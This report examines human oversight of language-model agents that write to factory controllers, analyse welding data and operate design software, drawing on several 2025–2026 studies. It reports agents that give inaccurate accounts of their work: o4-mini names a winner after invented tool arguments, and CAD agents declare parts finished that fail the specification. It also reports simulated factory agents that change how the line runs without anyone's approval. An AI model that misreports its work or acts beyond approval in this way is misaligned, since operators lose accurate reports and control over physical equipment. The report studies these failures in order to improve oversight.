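# Human Oversight of Language-Model Agents That Operate Factory Equipment and Engineering Software

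## How a language model comes to command a machine, and what oversight means

A large language model is a program that has learned from text to produce text. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop with other software, which carries out the actions specified in the model's output. These agents can now read sensors in a factory, write settings to machine controllers, direct robots and operate engineering software. Human oversight means keeping these actions under control by accepting or refusing them beforehand, watching and interrupting them, and examining them afterwards. The computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment are called operational technology. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, explains that they need different treatment from office computers because their programs act directly on the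 physical world, so an error can injure people, damage the environment or halt production.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer wraps it in a program that sends it a person's request, a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see) and descriptions of the available tools. Each description has a name, a sentence or two on what the tool does, and a schema (a formal list of the arguments the tool expects). The model replies with either an answer for the person or a tool call, which consists of the name of one tool and a value for each argument. The call has no effect on any machine until the surrounding program reads it and runs the function. The program then adds the returned value to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which produces another call or a final answer. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent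 Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes the same cycle as perception, reasoning and action, repeated until the agent reaches its goal.

Oversight can take place before or after a call is executed. Beforehand, software can check the call, refuse it or hold it for a person to review. Afterward, reviewers can examine the agent's trace, which is the stored sequence of calls and returned values from each round. Write commands need the most care because they change the state of a machine or controller, while other calls only read it.

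The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for this exchange. A server offers tools, and a client, the program that runs the model, requests the list of tools and sends the calls. Both the first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), and the current one, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommend "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". But the wording is "should", not "must", and the protocol prescribes no particular way for people to interact with tools, so whoever builds the client decides whether an operator sees a write command before the client sends it.

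Tools can also carry labels, such as "read-only" or "may destroy something". The cautious default is to assume that an unlabeled tool may both write and destroy. On the protocol's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that every label is a hint, so a label does not prevent a tool from doing anything.

When a tool rejects a value as out of range, the client should return the error to the model so that it can try again with different arguments. This rule is sensible for booking a flight, but on a factory machine it means the agent may respond to a rejection by trying another value, so the limit has to be right for whatever value comes next.

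### From the sensor to the production plan

Factories also use control loops, which are older and much faster than a language-model agent's loop. In the control loop that NIST describes, a sensor measures a physical property, a controller calculates a correction from the measurement and a set point (the target value), and an actuator such as a valve or motor acts on the process. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs a machine's control program in a fixed cycle. Operators watch the process and change set points on a screen called the human-machine interface.

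Engineers sort this equipment into levels using the ISA-95 standard. OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* page describes Level 0 as the physical process and Level 1 as the sensors and actuators. Level 2 contains the PLCs and other control systems, which respond in fractions of a second; Control Global's *ISA95 “Levels” for Enterprise Integration* (2008) also places the operator screens there. Level 3 covers production management, including schedules, recipes, quality checks and maintenance, on time frames of seconds to days. Level 4 covers business planning, on time frames of days to months.

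OPC UA gives machines from different makers a common way to expose their data to the levels above. An OPC UA server, which can run on the PLC itself, presents a machine as a tree of variables and callable functions. Each variable has an identifier and a data type. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats this uniform interface as a precondition for using language models in automation. In *Presidential Welcome March 2026* (2026), the president of the OPC Foundation, which maintains the standard, objects to calling OPC UA a protocol and prefers to call it a standardised way to model knowledge about machines, including what their data mean.

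To drive a motor, the model issues a tool call, and MCP carries it to the server that holds the tool. The tool's code then acts as an OPC UA client and writes a value to a variable on the PLC. The PLC's program reads the new value and drives the motor accordingly. The agent does roughly what an operator does, setting targets for a control loop that keeps running without it.

### Why safety functions stand apart

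Some machine functions exist only to protect people. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. *The SISTEMA Cookbook 6* (Apfeld, Hauke and Otto, 2015), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, describes a lathe whose doors an operator can open while it is running. Opening a door must stop all machine movement. A position switch on the door detects the opening, a safety switching device interprets the signal, and a frequency converter brings the axis to a controlled stop within 800 milliseconds. The axis must not start again while the door is open. None of these steps depends on what the production program is meant to do.

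Engineers normally keep such functions separate from ordinary control, and The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) explains the reasons for doing so in process plants. If the two shared components, one fault could disable both the control and the protection against its failure. Engineers also change ordinary control programs far more often than safety systems, and separation lets them do so without affecting the safety system. It also makes the safety system easier to validate and harder to tamper with. All of these reasons are stronger when a language model has write access, because it can make frequent changes that are not wholly predictable. If the systems are truly separate, the door switch will still stop the spindle even when an agent has set a wrong speed.

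How separate the safety system is from ordinary control varies from plant to plant. Older safety systems typically had their own hardware and no connection to anything else. The 61508 Association described integrated designs as increasingly common and warned that cyber risk grows with integration. In these designs, separate safety controllers share a network, and sometimes an engineering workstation, with ordinary control. Safety functions respond to hazards that the designers identified in a risk assessment, so they do not prevent product defects such as a coating that is too thin.

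### One command, step by step

Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, built about the simplest version of this arrangement. At the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, they connected language models to a Siemens S7-1500 PLC with four variables: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. The model had one tool to read a variable, one to overwrite it, and one to adjust it by an amount or a percentage. The adjust tool does the arithmetic for the model, which removes one source of error and lets smaller models do the job.

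The twenty-sixth test command is "Reduce speed by 10 and write 'Reset' in tf2". The client sends this sentence to the model with the tool descriptions and a system prompt. The prompt includes a dictionary of variables, which lists motor speed as a decimal number with the identifier ns=4;i=11 and the second text field as ns=4;i=13. The model should then make two calls, one to adjust the speed by −10 and one to write "Reset" to the text field. For each call, a Python function connects to the OPC UA server on the PLC, makes the change and returns a result. The client appends the result to the conversation, and the model reports to the operator.

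GPT-5 called the right tool on the right variable but gave the amount as 10 instead of -10, so the function raised the speed setting by 10. Every tool had worked, which makes this an orchestration error, a fault in how the agent used its tools.

A sign error misses the target by twice the requested change. If the operator wanted to lower a setting from 100 to 90, the error would raise it to 110. If the operator wanted a 50% cut in speed, the error would produce a 50% increase, and the machine would run at three times the intended speed. Reading the variable back would not necessarily expose the mistake, since in the first example 110 is the value the call specified.

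The researchers had GPT-5 Chat write fifty such commands, which they then reviewed. Fifteen commands involved one variable, fifteen involved two, ten involved three, and ten involved all four. A command counted as correct only if every variable it affected ended up with the right value. They gave the commands to three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run locally. The table shows Hofmann and colleagues' results, with failures converted to a rate per hundred.

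| Model | Correct out of 50 | Wrong per hundred | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 4 | Sign errors in two commands; in one of them also a repeated call |
| GPT-5 mini | 49 | 2 | Asked the operator for confirmation |
| GPT-5 nano | 48 | 4 | Misread the verb in two commands |
| GPT-oss:20b | 45 | 10 | Four sign errors; one confusion of "adjust" with "write" |
| Qwen3:32b | 45 | 10 | Three sign errors; repeated calls in two commands |

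The three GPT-5 models succeeded on 96 to 98% of commands and the two open-weight models on 90%. Across all five, 15 of 250 commands failed, or 6%. Each model was tested on only fifty commands, so the ranking among the GPT-5 models means very little. For two failures in fifty, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is roughly 0.5% to 14%. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better on commands this simple. But failures could be more common on a real machine, which has more than four variables and whose operators do not always phrase commands as neatly as a synthetic test does.

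GPT-5 mini failed only once, when it asked the operator to confirm its reading of the command, because the researchers scored questions as errors. That scoring is defensible for testing whether an interface carries out orders without follow-up questions. As a measure of control over a machine, it seems backwards to penalise the model for checking, since GPT-5 mini never wrote a wrong value.

The system prompt also held the machines' server addresses and any credentials the connection needed. With a cloud-hosted model, that text goes to an outside company's computers. Anyone who can read the prompt, or get the model to repeat it, may be able to connect to the PLC directly, and the agent's trace would not record the connection. The Python functions could hold the credentials instead, since only they open the connection. The set-up also had no approval step, where the system waits for a named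 person to accept the proposed action. The researchers mention that developers could add human approvals.

They later applied the approach to an industrial machine on which a robot arm spray-coats bundles of wire. The model can start whole sequences by writing text such as "Apply Coating" into a variable that the PLC's program recognises. When the operator asks for the process to start at 20% higher speed, the model issues two calls, one for the speed and one for the start. As the robot starts, the same model is queried again to compose a spoken reply, so the operator may hear what the agent has done only once the arm is moving. The researchers describe each process parameter's minimum and maximum as information the model can read, and they report no error rate for this machine.

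### Approving, supervising, auditing

With an approval step, a person would have seen command 26 before anything changed. Approving each action is the strictest form of oversight, and it can prevent a wrong write altogether. But the person has to notice the error, in this case a missing minus sign in a line of arguments, perhaps in the hundredth command they have reviewed that day. Approval also takes seconds, and NIST points out that people may be unable to meet a control process's timing requirements reliably. It suits set points and start commands, but not control inside the PLC's cycle.

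Under supervision, the agent acts without waiting for approval, and a person watches with the power to stop it. This takes less attention per action but lets some wrong commands through, so it works where the effects show up on a screen before they do harm. If the operator halts only the agent, the PLC keeps using the last value it received, and the speed stays at 110. Stopping the machine takes a separate control, and the emergency stop is a safety function. Somebody must also be able to run the process without the agent. NIST recommends designing plants so that they can fall back from full automation to operation with more human involvement, and then to manual operation.

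Auditing means reviewing the trace and the machine's logs afterwards. It can't prevent the action under review, but it can cover far more actions than anyone could approve one by one, and it reveals patterns. Hofmann and colleagues logged all four variables after every command, so they could establish that nine of the sixteen faults behind their failed commands were sign errors. A plant will probably want some of each kind of oversight, with approval for write commands that could hurt someone or ruin a batch.

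### Reliance and records

Oversight depends on people judging the agent well, and they can trust it too much or too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the first error as misuse, in which people overlook an assumption the automation depends on and rely on it inappropriately, and the second as disuse, in which they reject capabilities it does have. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance when a system is too complex for them to understand completely, which describes a language model fairly well. Trust is useful when it leads to appropriate reliance, which means accepting the agent's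 output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

The share of correct decisions an operator makes is a poor measure of oversight. If an agent gets 96 out of 100 commands right and the operator approves them all, the operator has made 96 correct decisions but caught none of the four errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it independently, encourages this behaviour. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* links over-reliance to failures of monitoring and biased decisions, and lists workload and the automation's reliability among the factors that affect how people monitor it. At GPT-5's rate in the Erlangen test, an operator would see 24 correct proposals for every wrong one, which is unlikely to keep them alert.

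Reviewers also need a record of the model's actions to check, but a readable record is easy to mistake for an understanding of the model. A trace of command 26 would contain a function name, a variable, the amount 10 and the returned value. An engineer could use it to establish what happened and where the mistake lay, but explaining why the model dropped the sign would take knowledge of the computations inside the model. Hofmann and colleagues ran into this limit with the repeated calls. Their records proved that the models had executed tools twice, but the researchers could only call it "likely" that the models had misread the returned result.

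The record is enough for many purposes. For example, engineers could replace the adjust tool with separate tools for increases and decreases without understanding GPT-5's internals, and the agent would then have no minus sign to omit. The record is much less useful for predicting what the agent will do in a new situation.

### Agents in real factories by late 2026

Few factories had got far with such agents by late 2026, and much of the public information comes from companies that sell the technology. *ChatGPT And GenAI Started It, Agentic AI Kept It Going*, an article by the analyst firm Verdantix, cites McKinsey research in which 4% of manufacturing firms were experimenting with or piloting AI agents and 1% were scaling them up. The figures appear to date from about 2025 and cover agents of every kind, so the share of firms whose agents had write access to a PLC was presumably smaller.

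Prosys OPC and Software Toolbox sell MCP interfaces to industrial data. Their announcements, *Prosys Forge 2026.1 Released* and *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, present these interfaces mainly as a way for AI applications to access that data. OPC Foundation (2026) announced in April that it would convert its more than 430 industry-specific information models into forms that suit agents and MCP. Holger Kenn, who leads the foundation's AI working group, said that to succeed, agents would have to be at least as correct and reliable as existing engineering approaches.

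Beckhoff, a German maker of control systems, has shown an agent that commands motion. Industry EMEA's *Natural Language Control Reaches Industrial Motion Systems* (2026), which relays the vendor's account, describes an exhibition piece at a February 2026 press preview in which spoken instructions moved floating transport carriers. Beckhoff announced a second exhibition piece for the Hannover trade fair in April, a robot that takes spoken instructions through MCP and plays chess against visitors. Beckhoff says the model interprets the instruction and the conventional controller enforces timing and safety limits.

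The vendor claim closest to everyday production concerns the planning levels. According to NVIDIA (2026), which sells the underlying technology, agents for Siemens's electronics factory in Erlangen respond to rush orders by running simulations that balance costs, existing orders, supplies and line set-ups. NVIDIA puts the possible cost savings at up to 20%. Its blueprint for such agents was still in early access in November 2026, and developers who use it have to define which decisions an operator must review.

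## Agents that misused correct tools: a test on a welding line's data

GPT-5's missing minus sign in the Erlangen test spoiled a single command. Many factory questions require a longer series of tool calls, because the answer depends on a whole batch of parts. Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (*Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, 2026) measured how often agents get such questions wrong when every tool works correctly. The University of Michigan and General Motors researchers connected six language models to the monitoring software for a welding process and asked questions such as which weld in a batch was made with the most worn tooling.

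### The welding process and its monitoring software

Ultrasonic metal welding clamps two pieces of metal together and vibrates them against each other about 20,000 times a second, so they bond without melting. Manufacturers use it to join the tabs and busbars (flat conductors) in lithium-ion batteries.

The vibrating horn and the fixed anvil wear over many welds, and some workpieces arrive with contaminated surfaces. Wear and contamination are hard to see on the factory floor, so software infers them from sensor data. Each weld, or cycle, produces about one second of data from four signals: the horn's power, its displacement, acoustic emission and microphone audio. The software reduces these to 624 numbers. One small neural network then classifies the tooling as new, worn or damaged, and another classifies the surface as clean, polished or contaminated. The team had 268 usable cycles from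 a controlled experiment that covered all nine combinations of tooling and surface condition.

The researchers tested each network on conditions they had left out of its training. The tooling classifier was right 92.2% of the time and the surface classifier only 56.8%.

### Ten tools and one loaded cycle

The agent had ten tools. One listed files, one read the first lines of a file and one searched files for text. A fourth, load_cycle, loaded a cycle into working memory. The other six read from the loaded cycle and returned its classification, the probability of each class, a summary of each sensor, the most distinctive features, the classifier's calibration data or a slice of the raw signal.

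Those six act on whichever cycle the agent loaded last instead of taking a cycle number, so the result of a call depends on the calls before it. This makes the interface stateful. In a stateless design, every call would name its cycle. The team kept the stateful design because the existing monitoring code works that way.

None of the ten tools can change a machine. But load_cycle changes the state of the software, and most of the trouble in this test came from agents losing track of that state.

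### Six questions with exact answers

All the models answered every question about a single cycle correctly, so the researchers concentrated on six harder questions. Five concern the same eight cycles, listed from 12798 to 12970, and one compares two cycles. The table gives each question, its correct answer and the number of correct attempts in Ajenifujah and colleagues' main test, where six models tried each question three times.

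| Question | Correct answer | Correct out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Which cycle has the highest probability of worn tooling? (first listed wins a tie) | 12891 | 13 |
| Which cycle has the highest surface-classifier confidence? (first listed wins a tie) | 12798 | 13 |
| Which is the first cycle whose tooling is not new? | 12891 | 14 |
| Which cycle has the largest average displacement signal? | 12915 | 15 |
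| Which sensor differs most between two given cycles? | Microphone | 17 |
| In how many cycles is the tooling classifier less than 99% confident? | 0 | 18 |

Before each attempt, the test software applied the question's rule directly to the monitoring model's outputs and stored the result. The agent then had up to 40 turns and 60 tool calls to reach an answer, which had to match the stored result exactly. No person or second language model judged the answers.

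The agent's tools and the answer key use the same routines, which always return the same value for the same cycle. If the classifier mistakes a worn horn for a new one, the key contains the same mistake, and an agent that faithfully reports the classifier's output is still marked correct. A wrong answer can only come from how the agent chose, ordered or combined its tool calls, which makes it an orchestration error. The team compared the values the tools had returned with those behind the key and found no mismatch.

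This design cannot detect errors in the monitoring model. Given the surface classifier's limited accuracy, an answer about surfaces may well be wrong about the actual metal even if it earns full marks.

Two of the questions are also easier to pass by accident than they look. The right answer to the surface question is the first cycle listed. The correct count of low-confidence cycles is zero, so an agent that checked only one of the eight cycles would still have answered correctly. The perfect record on that question is therefore weak evidence that the agents checked every cycle.

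### Results by model

Ajenifujah and colleagues ran the main test in July 2026. They also asked each model three of the questions in nine different wordings, three times each. The times and costs below are averages per attempt from that second test.

| Model | Main test, correct out of 18 | Reworded questions, correct out of 81 | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 80 | 24 | $0.08 |
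| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 80 | 41 | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 72 | 39 | $0.32 |
| o4-mini | 17 | 69 | 28 | $0.05 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 12 | 58 | 26 | $0.02 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7 | 44 | 12 | $0.05 |

The three Anthropic models made no mistakes in the main test, and OpenAI's o4-mini made one. The two gpt-4.1 models together got barely half of their answers right, and the larger one did worse than the smaller one.

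The four stronger models all belong to families that offer a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. But the researchers left that mode off for the Anthropic models, so it can't explain those models' scores. When they turned it on for Opus and Sonnet, on questions both already answered correctly, Opus used no reasoning tokens and Sonnet used a few hundred with no change in accuracy.

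### Replaying the failures

To find out why the agents failed, the team reran the four questions that had caused nearly all the errors, this time storing the value each call returned. Of 72 attempts, 15 failed. Replaying a trace means going through the stored calls in order and working out which values the agent had obtained before it answered.

In ten of the 15 failures, the agent never obtained a value it needed to determine the answer, which the researchers call incomplete coverage. In four, it had every value it needed but applied the rule wrongly (an aggregation error). In the remaining one, it made invalid tool calls. The two gpt-4.1 models accounted for 13 of the failures.

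Most failures were also orchestration errors in *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a broader test of industrial maintenance. These errors included making valid calls in the wrong order and stopping too early. *PHMForge* gave agents 99 scenarios involving equipment such as bearings, aircraft engines and battery cells, with 39 tools served through MCP. The best agent solved 80.8%. Malformed calls were rare among the leading models and more common among small open-weight ones. *PHMForge* counts malformed calls separately from orchestration errors, whereas the welding study counts them together, so their figures are not directly comparable.

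Agents in that benchmark also scored 21.3 percentage points lower when they had to find the relevant data set themselves. The welding agents did not have to do this because they received a list of cycles.

### Eight loads before the first reading

The obvious way to find the first cycle whose tooling is not new is to check the cycles in order. Sonnet 4.6 loaded and classified the listed cycles one at a time, starting with 12798 and stopping at the fourth, 12891. It made 12 tool calls, including four file look-ups, over 11 turns.

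In its first turn, gpt-4.1 instead requested all eight loads. Each load replaced the one before, so only the last cycle, 12970, remained in memory. The model then called the classifier once, received the result for 12970 and answered 12798. It gave the same wrong answer in all three attempts. The limits of 60 calls and 40 turns did not cause the error, since each attempt used only 9 calls and 3 turns.

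In nine of the 15 audited failures, the agent made eight consecutive loads and then named the first cycle listed. In five of these, it never retrieved the value that determined the correct answer. In the other four, it retrieved that value but still named the first cycle.

The agents may have chosen the first cycle because repeated readings of a single loaded cycle look like a tie, and the rule for the worn-tooling question breaks ties in favor of the first cycle listed. An agent that did this would have applied the rule correctly to values it had attached to the wrong cycles. Ajenifujah and colleagues also suspect that the agents struggled mostly with keeping track of which cycle was loaded, and much less with the arithmetic.

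A technician who trusted the answer 12798 would conclude that the tooling had worn out three cycles earlier than the monitoring model indicated. Cycle 12798 is real and comes from the right batch, and the researchers think a technician would have no reason to question it, though they did not test whether people notice such errors. The problem is obvious in the trace, which contains eight loads followed by a single reading.

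### Invented sensor values

The only failure of tool use came from o4-mini, on the question about the displacement signal. The sensor-summary tool takes no arguments because it acts on the loaded cycle, but o4-mini passed it made-up sensor values in seven of its eight calls. The test software rejected each of these calls with an explicit error message. The model still named a winner, although it had received a real summary for only one cycle.

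o4-mini also invented arguments when the researchers reworded the question, making 87 such calls across all nine wordings. The researchers saw no invented arguments from the Anthropic models. o4-mini scored 17 out of 18 on the main test, so its score there showed little sign of the problem.

Returning errors to the model, as MCP recommends, did not help here. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide recommends a strict mode that makes every call conform to the tool's schema. Strict mode would presumably have prevented the invented arguments, but it would not have stopped the model from choosing a winner after reading one of eight cycles.

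A rule-based check could do that before the answer reaches a technician. Ordinary software could go through the trace, work out which cycle each valid reading belonged to, and reject the answer if any required cycle is missing. The displacement question requires all eight cycles, and the question about the first cycle that is not new requires every cycle up to the one the agent names. Such a check would catch incomplete coverage but not aggregation errors. To catch those, the software would also have to apply the rule, which would make the agent's answer unnecessary.

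### One call at a time

In October 2026 the researchers changed one setting for gpt-4.1. By default, OpenAI's interface lets a model request several tool calls in the same turn, a feature known as parallel tool calls. The researchers turned this off, which limited the model to at most one call per turn, and asked it each of the six questions ten times. It answered correctly 60 out of 60 times, compared with 25 out of 60 under the default setting.

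The eight loads share a single slot in memory, so the agent has to read each cycle before it loads the next, even though the loads look independent and requesting them together seems reasonable. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026), a benchmark of parallel tool use, expresses the general rule as a graph in which a step may run only after every step it depends on is complete. It lists 14 types of error, including mistakes about what can run in parallel. A survey, *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), calls keeping the state intact the central challenge of parallel tool use.

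Stronger models have not fully mastered this kind of planning either, and agents often reach the right result despite planning poorly or handling errors badly. In Guan and colleagues' simulated tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 95% of the easier set but averaged only 69 out of 100 on a rubric that scored its plans, its diagnosis of errors and its recovery from them.

With one call per turn, gpt-4.1 received the result of each load before it chose its next step. It could still have loaded all eight cycles in a row without reading each one before the next load. The improvement is therefore a change in what this model tends to do, and another model might respond differently.

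Turning off parallel calls also has a disadvantage. *W&D* (2026), a study of research agents, explains that parallel calls reduce both waiting time and cost because the agent needs fewer turns. Fewer turns also helped in the welding test, since each turn resends the whole conversation. On the reworded questions, gpt-4.1 with its default setting took in about 22,500 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, compared with 75,600 for Haiku. It was also the fastest model, although part of that speed came from skipping work.

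Redesigning the tools is probably a better remedy. OpenAI's guide advises developers to combine functions that always run in sequence and to structure arguments so that invalid states cannot arise. Here, one tool could take a cycle number, load that cycle and classify it. The agent would not have to keep track of which cycle was loaded, and eight calls could safely run in parallel as long as the code behind them kept the cycles separate. The agent might still skip a cycle, but a tool that accepted the whole list and returned a table would remove most of that risk. Ajenifujah and colleagues are now testing tools that require the cycle to be specified in every call.

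The choice matters even more for write commands. Suppose an agent has one tool to select a spindle and another to set the selected spindle's speed. If it selects eight spindles in one turn and then sends eight speeds, every speed goes to the eighth spindle. The Erlangen tools avoided this problem because each call named the variable to change.

### Rewording the questions

The nine wordings ranged from a bare instruction to a long story with a distracting detail. Longer prompts did not make the questions consistently harder, and the gap between the two gpt-4.1 models and the rest remained. Each model's errors clustered on one question. For example, gpt-4.1-mini named the first cycle listed in 16 of its 27 attempts at the worn-tooling question.

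Opus also got that question wrong in 9 of 27 attempts, but for a different reason. Five of the eight cycles have probabilities of worn tooling so close to 1 that they differ by only a few billionths. Opus treated a difference of about 2.6 billionths as meaningful and did not choose the cycle that should have won the tie. Haiku and Sonnet each made the same mistake once.

The five cycles are equally worn for maintenance purposes, so Opus's errors would do a plant almost no harm. Naming a cycle with new tooling as the most worn would be a more serious mistake, but exact-match scoring penalises both mistakes equally. Opus's score of 72 out of 81 therefore understates how useful it was. Anyone writing such a question for a real plant should specify how close two values must be to count as a tie.

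### How far the results carry

The study covers one welding process, one set of tools and two vendors. Most conditions had three attempts per question, all on the same few cycles. Even 18 correct answers out of 18 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 15%. A batch of eight is also small, and the researchers have not yet tested factory-sized batches.

Most of the failures came from models that OpenAI is retiring. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini. In October OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini on 14 January 2027. Current models would probably do much better on these six questions. The short notice is also a problem for a plant that relies on a hosted model, because the plant must retest its agent each time the vendor retires the model.

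Better models may also make errors that are harder to spot. In *CADWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate design software through its screens, weaker agents mostly failed to produce any file. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 saved readable files more often, but many of those files contained the wrong structure or geometry. A reviewer would easily notice a missing file but would have to measure the part to find these errors.

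The welding agents advised people and had no write access, so a wrong answer could affect the machine only if a technician acted on it. A short script could have answered all six questions perfectly, and the researchers used one to compute the answer key. The agent can also take questions in ordinary language that nobody has written a script for, but a plant that asks the same question every shift would do better to run a script.

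Finally, the tools in this test always worked. Real equipment can have hidden faults, and software tools can fail without reporting it.

### Tools that fail without an error message

*AgentsCAD* (George, Keefe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adapts designs for 3D printers, which build parts from layers of plastic and often print overhanging surfaces poorly. A language model recommends changes, such as turning the part or rounding an edge, and conventional software applies them to the design file. That software may fail to make a change and not report an error. To catch these "silent modifier failures", the system renders the finished part from four angles and asks a second model yes-or-no questions about the images. The paper does not report how often this check caught a problem.

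In the test on a birdhouse, the visual check returned two inconclusive answers because the images lacked detail. For this one part, a calculation from its geometry was more informative. It found no remaining overhangs that needed fixing and a change in volume of only 0.75%, about what the intended modification should cause.

In early runs without two geometry tools, the same system's model made up rotation angles, much as o4-mini had invented values. In one case it proposed +45° where the correct rotation was −30°, and reported with high confidence that the part had no overhangs. These errors disappeared from the test cases once the model could use the tools to calculate the rotation and check the result.

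Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, counted silent failures. They asked four models to write code that builds mechanical parts from a written specification. The code can run and the part can look plausible even if a hole is in the wrong place, so the researchers used software to measure every part. When the models wrote the code in one go, they declared the part finished in 153 of 156 attempts, and 22 of the 156 (14.1%) produced a valid solid that did not meet the specification. Requiring the agent to see measurements of its final part before it could declare completion reduced this to 5 in 156 (3.2%). One ambiguous specification, for a bracket, inflates both figures, which fall to 11.1% and 1.4% without it.

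The timing of the check seems to matter as much as the feedback. When the researchers gave agents the same measurements but let them declare completion without seeing the results for their final version, silent failures rose from 5 to 14, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The share of completion claims that were correct fell more clearly, from 96% to 68%.

An agent that is required to measure a part may still not act on the result. One agent made a bushing whose hole stopped at 15 of the required 30 millimetres. It reported this in its final message but still declared the part done. Software that compared the measurement with the specification could have rejected that claim.

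For write commands, the equivalent is to check the machine's state after each call. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a wrapper that checks whether a call had its intended effect before deciding whether to retry it. This matters most when a call times out, because the change may have gone through without a confirmation. If a command to reduce a motor's speed by 10 times out after the controller has applied it, retrying without checking reduces the speed by another 10.

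## Agents running a simulated factory with hidden faults

Some machines confirm a command that had no effect. A conveyor may report that it has moved a plate when it hasn't, and a program that relies on the report will carry on as if it had. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Kay Köhle and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich hid such faults in a simulated factory and tested whether the agents running it could notice them and work around them unaided. The agents usually recovered, as the researchers wanted, but they did so by changing how the factory ran without anyone's approval.

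### The factory and its tools

The simulation is modelled on a small demonstration line in a laboratory. A hexagonal conveyor links six modules, one at each edge: a plate dispenser, two assembly modules, an inspection module, a recycling module and a delivery module. The product is a plate carrying up to five wooden blocks. If a plate fails inspection, the recycling module removes the blocks and assembly starts again.

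Each module has an OPC UA server that offers a few functions, such as inserting a block or loading a plate. A separate MCP server for each module presents these functions to the model as tools. Only the MCP server holds the machine's address, whereas the Erlangen test included it in the prompt. Nearly every call is a write command.

A program called the state tracker records where each plate is, which parts of the belt are occupied, which blocks remain and what the inspections found. It updates the record from the simulation's messages. The agents receive the current record at the top of every prompt, so unlike the welding agents, they don't have to keep track of the state themselves.

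Before each call, another program uses the record to work out which tools can physically be used at that moment and removes the others from the model's list. For example, the inspection tool is not listed until a plate is inside the inspection module. This filter prevents calls to unusable tools without relying on the model's judgement.

The filter does not stop an agent from taking an action that is possible but unwise, such as sending plate after plate to a broken assembly module. It also seems to remove only whole tools, so an agent that may move a plate can still move it the wrong way. Rule-based checks on each proposal can be stricter. The filter also depends on the state record, so if the record lists a plate in the wrong place, the filter may remove the tool the agent needs.

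### One coordinator, six peers or a single agent

Köhle and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the work. In the first, a coordinator agent controls the conveyor and delegates tasks to six specialist agents, one per module. The coordinator sees the whole factory, and its instructions include the routing rules. In the second, the six module agents work as peers without a coordinator. Each can move plates along its own edge of the conveyor and message certain neighbours. In the third, a single agent has every tool and does all the work.

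All the agents ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, on a local workstation. The researchers left some randomness in its output so that the agents would try different recovery strategies from run to run. This makes sense in an experiment, but a supervisor who has seen one recovery can't assume that the next will be the same.

The researchers ran each of nine challenges ten times per arrangement. The table shows how many runs ended with the order fulfilled.

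| Challenge | Coordinator | Peers | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3. Ordinary orders of increasing complexity | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 4. Empty block magazine, which an operator must refill | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5. One defective block, found at inspection | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6. Two orders at once | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 7. Every block in the first assembly module defective | 2 | 9 | 10 |
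| 8. First assembly module reports success but places no blocks | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 9. Conveyor reports success but the plate does not move | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean solve rate | 87% | 93% | 93% |

The six easier challenges raise the average scores considerably. On the three with hidden faults, the peers and the single agent each solved 24 of 30 runs (80%), and the coordinator solved 19 (63%). With only ten runs per challenge, even a perfect score on one challenge is compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%.

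In challenge 7, the coordinator kept sending the plate back and forth between the faulty assembly module and inspection, without ever trying the other assembly module. The failed runs averaged about 17 minutes and two million tokens before they timed out. Even the two successful runs took 258 and 292 tool calls, when an agent that already knew about the fault could have finished in 18. On a real line, a loop like this would use up parts and machine time.

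The single agent switched modules in all ten runs. In one run, its reasoning included "maybe I should try the other assembly module (edge 2) just in case". This reads more like a sensible guess than the emergent fault diagnosis the researchers describe. The guess was enough to complete the order, but a maintenance technician would still have to find out what was wrong with the first module.

The researchers ran the single agent without the state record to measure how much the record helped. The mean solve rate fell from 93% to 88%, a difference of about five runs in ninety. Success on the conveyor fault fell from four runs to two, and on each of the other two hidden faults from ten to nine. These numbers are too small to show much, but the record plausibly helps because an agent that has to infer the state from its own past commands can't easily tell a broken machine from its own mistake.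 The researchers report no similar test of the tool filter.

### The conveyor that reported success

For challenge 9, the researchers disabled the clockwise stretch of belt from edge 0 to edge 1. The command to move a plate across it returned success, but the plate stayed at edge 0. The only sign of a fault was that this reply did not match the actual state of the factory.

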